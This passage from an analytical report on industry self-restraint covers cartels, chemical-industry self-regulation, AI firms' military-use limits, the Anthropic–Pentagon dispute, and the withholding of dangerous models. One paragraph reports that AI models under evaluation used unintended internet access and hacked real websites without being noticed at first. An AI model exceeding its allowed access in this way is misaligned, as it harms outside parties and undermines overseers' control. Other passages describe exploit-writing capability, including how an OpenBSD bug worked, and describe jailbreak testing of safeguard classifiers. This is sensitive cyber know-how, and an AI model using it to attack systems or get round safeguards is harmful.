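By this reasoning, Amazon should have resumed selling facial recognition to police long ago, because the suppliers outside the halt never stopped. It has held back for more than six years, so it must have some other reason. Reputation is one possible reason. If being exposed as the firm that broke the rule reduced its payoff by 3 in every later period, p would fall from 7 to 4 and the threshold for T = 1 would fall to 0.5. Staff who would resign over a broken promise have a similar effect.

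Fear of harm is harder to include in the formula. A firm that thinks a technology is dangerous may keep its ban even when breaking it would be profitable. But if it expects a careless rival to go ahead anyway, the same fear can lead it to go first.

The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that they all follow the first to break the rule. But when xAI let Grok undress people in images, the other leading AI companies kept their prohibitions. And a firm that expects a permanent lead from moving first has no reason to fear that rivals will catch up and reduce its profit to p.

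### How long cartels last

Cartels give the best evidence on whether real companies behave this way. Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7, and a third of those that lasted more than five years also lasted more than ten. These figures may be too high, as with any sample of convicted cartels.

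The researchers then estimated how each feature of a cartel affected its risk of ending in a given year. Cartels with a member close to bankruptcy were more likely to break up, as the model predicts for a firm with a low δ. Changes in market interest rates, which should also affect patience, had no visible effect on otherwise stable cartels.

Punishment worked less well than the theory suggests. About a third of the cartels had a plan for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and cartels with such a plan were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," though retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble.

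Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, sometimes after a member had reported the cartel to them. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under investigation, confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel was no longer raising prices much because Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not disclose another cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Outside suppliers could also end a cartel without the authorities. Chinese producers raised their share of the vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it the following year.

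An earlier review by the same economists, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, supports this emphasis on outsiders, though its findings vary by type of study. In its 19 detailed industry histories, new competitors were the main cause of just over a third of breakdowns, and cheating caused fewer than a tenth. In studies of larger samples, "cheating and disagreement" accounted for between 24% and 59%, but that label also covers quarrels over how to divide the market. Cartels in several industries failed at first and did better later. Swedish brewers tried for about a decade before they formed a working cartel in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906, after learning to check on one another, lasted fifty years.

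### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles a safety pledge more closely than a cartel does. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a 1984 gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. All members had to adopt codes containing over 100 management practices. They graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

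King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They took the yearly emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and line of business. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members of the program. After 1990, members improved no faster than outsiders, and in some estimates they improved more slowly.

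The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in that decade, so a member could point to real progress that Responsible Care had not caused. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to improve their reputations and then made little effort. They contrasted the programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant down. They cautioned that Responsible Care was a single case.

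Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pointed out that these statistics were weak because companies choose whether to join, and because few plants changed status during the study, which made any effect hard to detect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for self-selection by using features of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution, and some of their estimates showed a 7 to 9% increase in toxic air pollution relative to plant size. The published version put the increase in total toxic pollution at about 16%. Members do seem to have had fewer accidents, though, with estimates ranging from under one to about three fewer per 100 plants a year. A single accident can ruin a company, so firms may have had more reason to follow the safety rules.

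As a remedy, the association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no detectable effect on accidents.

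This is hard to reconcile with the advice in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where King lists the features of successful programmes as impartial checks, pressure from governments or campaigners, and a forum for changing the rules. One possible explanation is that the original codes specified which practices companies should adopt but set no level of pollution. An inspector can certify that a company has a waste-reduction plan even if its waste stays the same.

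### Technologies that people chose not to use

Researchers who study abandoned technologies ask whether anyone ever gives up a valuable one. The fuller posting of Maas's essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, lists dozens of possible cases and notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. But cost, political infighting or a belief that the technology wouldn't work explains many of the decisions on his list, and Maas finds sincere concern about risk in only a few.

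The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where people gave up a large benefit to avoid harming others. Its strongest examples are geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It roughly estimates that avoiding such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost trillions of dollars and led to at least 100,000 deaths. These examples show that people can hold back from a technology even when it is very valuable. They also involve technologies that someone could stop at an early step, as when an ethics board refuses a trial or campaigners block a first experiment.

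Arms control is the closest match to a pact between rivals. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past successes and failures and concluded that the outcome depends on whether states want the limit, after weighing the weapon's military value against its horror, and whether they can make it work. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because they are unreliable and hard to control, while AI will probably be harder to restrain because of its great military and commercial value.

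The incentive model leaves out the difficulty of checking compliance. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that states resist inspections because the openness that proves a state is keeping its word can also expose its weaknesses to a rival. Companies have the same problem with trade secrets. A shorter T makes a pact easier to keep, but shortening it may require firms to show each other more than they safely can.

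According to Maas, one state or company could more easily hold back alone when development was long and uncertain and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution owned the whole project, or when the public disliked the technology. He considers these conditions weak or absent in AI, where companies can sell each improved model while they build the next.

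## AI companies' limits on military use

The American military is one of the largest and most powerful buyers waiting for improved AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published limits on what it may do with their products. These were supplier refusals, like Amazon's halt on selling facial recognition to police. But the Defense Department had far more power to retaliate against an AI company than any police force had against Amazon, and in 2026 it tried to use that power.

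### Project Maven and Google's list

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out people and vehicles in the footage. Google supplied some of that software, and many of its staff learned of this only in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. Google said that the software only flagged images for people to review.

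More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war" and warning that the project would hurt hiring. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, although leaked emails suggested its managers had hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Software that sorts drone footage arguably does not have injury as its principal purpose, so the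 list might not have excluded Maven.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Maven continued without Google. The data company Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 the army gave it a $480 million contract for the system that grew out of the project.

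On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI uses it would refuse. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google no longer names any use it will refuse, and instead commits to human oversight and respect for international law, general standards that are much harder to break than a ban.

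The employees who had pushed Google to adopt the original rule also had less influence by then. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A rule adopted to calm employees probably lasts only while they can pressure the company.

### OpenAI's shorter policy

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy barred activities with a high risk of physical harm and gave "military and warfare" as one example. On 10 January OpenAI rewrote the policy and removed those words. The news site The Intercept spotted the change two days later. The new version still prohibited harming people and developing or using weapons.

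OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember, and that some national security work suited its mission. Its example was a project with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to make widely used software more secure. That is a fair argument against the old wording, since armies also do ordinary work such as running payrolls and hospitals. But a supplier has far more trouble enforcing the new rule, which banned certain uses, than the old one, which banned a customer. By the end of 2024 OpenAI was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it offered similar ones to Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

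### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic never barred the military from using its Claude models, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used them since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic relied entirely on the contract for these limits. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Department asked Claude to do.

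In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do so much surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

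The word "lawful" mattered because American law leaves both uses partly open. No statute forbids autonomous weapons, and the Department can rewrite its policy requiring human judgement over the use of force. Agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and AI makes it practical to combine that data into profiles of huge numbers of people.

The Department said it had no interest in either use. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly over who sets the limits. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

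Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were at odds, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Department needed it. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department what it wanted.

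### Retaliation

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Congress had created the power to exclude a "supply chain risk" in 2010 out of concern that adversaries would sabotage military computer systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified using it on Anthropic. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed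 Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude within days. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

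### OpenAI's contract

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it would supply models for the Department's classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic had just lost its contracts for requesting terms that sounded very similar.

OpenAI's terms were different, though, because it accepted use "for all lawful purposes". According to the excerpt it published, the Department may not let the system direct autonomous weapons by itself "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so OpenAI's limit loosens if the Department relaxes its policy. A few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and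 sloppy".

OpenAI also relied on technical control. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, with some of its engineers cleared to oversee the work. Anthropic had nothing comparable, so if OpenAI's safeguards work, its contract could restrain the Department more than Anthropic's did, despite its weaker wording. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement because the full contract is not public.

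### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so it sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March. According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she found nothing in the law to support the "Orwellian notion" behind the label.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the sabotage theory rested on the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted. Lin thought that claim was hard to reconcile with the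 fact that officials had kept negotiating after the label and were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second law, a 2018 act on government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges refused because they saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war.

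According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson thought Hegseth had spectacularly overstepped.

The court split the same way on 25 September, ruling two to one for the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk in the Department's systems. The judges' remarks in May point to a problem with that view. Every large AI model is unpredictable and opaque, including those the Department bought instead, so only distrust of the company can justify treating Anthropic differently. CCIA, a technology trade association that had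 filed a brief for Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might get them the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

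The court does not seem to have answered the petition by early December 2026. Until it does, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin ruled against the wider measures, namely Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. At the time, Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling.

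### What one large customer can do

A supplier that turns away an ordinary customer loses one sale. Losing its contract with the Department would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of its annual revenue, which the company said in February was running at about $14 billion.

Hegseth's power over Anthropic came from the Department's other suppliers. By forbidding them to deal with Anthropic, he put at risk sales that had nothing to do with the Department. In the incentive model, this lowers what a firm earns by refusing, while giving a contract to a rival that accepts raises what a firm earns by giving in. The ban also served as a warning to other companies, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

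Anthropic has nonetheless held out for nine months and seems to have kept both limits. It has done so partly out of conviction, telling the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its staff and customers may also have rewarded the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the deadline.

But Anthropic never faced the full punishment. Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, and the government still wanted Anthropic's products. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos while the label was in force. A company with a weaker product, or one that had to wait two years for a ruling, might well have given in. The pressure had also partly worked before the public quarrel, when Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions.

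The Department had a new supplier on the day of its deadline. Anthropic's limits still bar Claude from two uses, at least on paper, but they do not apply to other companies' models. Nobody outside the government knows whether it uses any AI in those ways, so it is unclear whether the ban has held or the Department has evaded it.

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The serious argument behind this is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Department's budget, but neither can remove the chief executive of an AI company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Department call them for permission whenever it needed an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for that permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

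Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the Department must be able to demand more from a supplier of critical AI than Lin allowed. He also filed what appears to be the only outside brief supporting the government. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin accepted that the Department may choose any supplier it likes. The two sides therefore agree on more than their language suggests, but they disagree about whether a company may sell to the military on conditions and whether the government may do more than switch suppliers.

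Anthropic's case for restricting military use of Claude is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. It knows better than any general how often Claude makes mistakes, and a manufacturer isn't making policy when it says its product is unfit for some purpose. Its objection to surveillance rests on a political judgement that the law has fallen behind the technology, which Congress should fix. However, the people under surveillance would be the voters. An administration has an interest in reading its own powers broadly, so "lawful" is weak protection while the administration decides what the word covers.

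The case for punishing the company is much weaker. Anthropic had offered to help the Department replace it, and rivals were ready to step in, so its refusal could not have stopped any lawful operation for long. If one company made the only usable model, or if all the leading companies agreed on the same limits, a few executives really would be deciding what the military could do. With several willing suppliers, a private limit is easy to defend on democratic grounds, mainly because the government can easily switch to another supplier.

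## AI models withheld for their dangerous capabilities

Anthropic sold a model widely but barred the military from two uses of it. AI companies have also kept whole models from the public because of what the models can do. In a restricted release, a company gives a model only to chosen users or publishes it in stages. Companies have worried that a model could break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or imitate a real person's voice, but the first well-known case concerned written text.

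### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a passage of text so fluently that the company feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At first OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million. It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million on 20 August, and shared larger versions privately with researchers who studied misuse.

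Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model of their own. They had followed OpenAI's published method, gathered a similar collection of web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By then, OpenAI had withheld its own model for just over six months.

OpenAI released the full version on 5 November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Readers in a Cornell University survey had rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, so releasing it added little danger. OpenAI thought the staged release was worthwhile because it gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise the text. The model was probably too weak to be worth misusing, since its longer passages soon became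 incoherent.

### Voice Engine

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company gave the tool to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

Restricting Voice Engine did not delay the spread of voice cloning, because rivals were already selling it. ElevenLabs had opened its service to the public in January 2023, and within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in a primary.

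Voice cloning is still easy to buy. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against cloning a voice without the speaker's consent. In late 2025 OpenAI began offering custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent. The warning to banks had a limited effect. In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints to authorise large transfers.

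### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic had a much stronger reason for caution when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to release the model to the public.

An attacker who finds a software flaw still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running commands on another person's machine. Anthropic's models before Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws but rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit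 twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it experiment. They gave each copy of the model a different file, then had a final copy check whether the reported bugs were real and important.

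One bug had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When parts of a message go missing in transit, the receiving computer reports which stretches arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could send a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would then treat that start as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The thousand runs that uncovered this bug and several dozen others cost under $20,000.

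The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level of exercise that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected system.

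### From chosen partners to a public version

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. More than 40 others that maintain important software also received it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

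On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, ending a nine-week delay.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for every kind of request. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

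The biology filter is deliberately broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its newest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and beat specialised models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The filter also blocks most legitimate biologists, so Anthropic planned to lift it for selected researchers.

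Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic had thus replaced its ban with conditional access, much as Google and Facebook did with cryptocurrency adverts.

On 12 June the US government briefly imposed a stricter rule, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both new models. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. It believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts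 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had added another classifier to block exploit attempts.

### How soon others caught up

OpenAI was already close behind. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. OpenAI also launched GPT-5.5, a general model, that spring. The table shows how many times in ten attempts each model completed AISI's simulated network attack, based on figures from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

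| Model | Who could use it | Complete attacks | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Nobody outside testing | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Chosen partners | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | 3 | Not given |
| Best public American models by August 2026 | Public, with safeguards | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone who downloads it | 1 | 17 |

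With only ten attempts, luck could explain the difference between three and six. But public models had matched Mythos Preview on this test within about four months. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer could not easily have done the same.

Open-weight models lack that protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its estimate could not show whether open-weight models would repeat such a large jump.

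The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it could complete the network attack but was much weaker at writing exploits. It never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published the weights. After that, Moonshot could not switch off Kimi K3 the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

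### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing*. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies that owned their code could act on the findings immediately.

Fixes to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, came much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Serious bugs took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

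Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three weeks after giving those figures. Anthropic's evidence showed that people could find flaws much faster than they could fix them, so another month of restriction would have helped mainly if it brought in more people to fix them. The filters on Fable 5 extended the protection somewhat. The important deadline for the open-source projects was the arrival of an unfiltered model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

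### Was it marketing?

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. InfoQ (2026) quoted some commenters who recalled GPT-2, another model that its developer had announced and then held back.

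Critics have a good case that Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws has been overstated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of data-transfer software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the tools he had used before.

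Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion about exploits. Across about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model. The announcement was good publicity and drew much of the attention to the discovery of flaws, where the advance was less certain, but the danger Anthropic cited was real.

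Anthropic's record of fixes is harder to check. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claim of 421 repaired flaws with Anthropic's public ledger. It found only 82 entries with a standard public identifier and 77 with a GitHub advisory, and the separate lists did not match the main one. Developers sometimes fix a bug without giving it a public number, so the shortfall does not prove that the fixes never happened, but it does prevent outsiders from confirming how much the delay achieved.

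### Who gets the model first

A restricted release lets one private company decide who gets a powerful tool early. Most of the first Glasswing partners were very large companies, and some, such as Google and Microsoft, compete with Anthropic or with smaller firms that had no access. Anthropic can answer that these companies maintain software used by billions of people, so fixing their products protects the most users. This is a fair defence of the first list but a weaker one for a permanent arrangement. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work.

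The developer also keeps full access for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2 in a risk report. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trained but did not intend to release, so it did not present the model as too dangerous to sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was nonetheless using Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and other work. It had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

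In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, but was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work or held it back because releasing it would help competitors. Either way, outsiders cannot test the model, so they cannot measure how long rivals take to match it.

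Keeping a model inside the company does little to reduce the risk that it will misuse the access its developer gives it. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice such misuse. In one set of evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. When a model is public, many outside users may spot bad behaviour, though they can also use the model to cause harm.

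### Promises to stop

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks that set rules in advance for when to withhold a model. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. These if-then commitments are meant to settle the rule before a finished product, and the money it could earn, makes the decision harder.

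Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out safety levels with stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The policy had led Anthropic to add protections but had never forced a pause.

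In February 2026, during the dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause development even if competitors did not. It would now delay development only if its leaders judged both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors continued would help nobody. Anthropic instead offered regular risk reports, published safety goals and recommendations for the whole industry. It omits some passages from the public versions of the reports but shows them to its technical staff and some outside reviewers.

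Kaplan's argument has force, but under the new wording a company has made no promise to stop when it is level with its rivals, which is when competition is strongest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added similar escape clauses. Since April 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

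Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview only six weeks after weakening its policy. Hacking was not among the policy's core dangers, so the company acted on its own judgement and could reverse the decision at any time. Mowshowitz expects companies in general to behave this way, rewriting a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless, and holding back an obviously risky model even if it stays below the threshold. The August report also reworded two thresholds, and the one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise". Mowshowitz thinks the companies' recent decisions have been good, but wants them to make real sacrifices before they loosen a rule, especially when a release is waiting on it.

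## The September 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI

Anthropic decided alone to hold back Mythos Preview. Five months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed within nine hours. By early December 2026 outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, but the four companies still had no common limit on how fast they developed AI.

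### Nine hours on a Saturday

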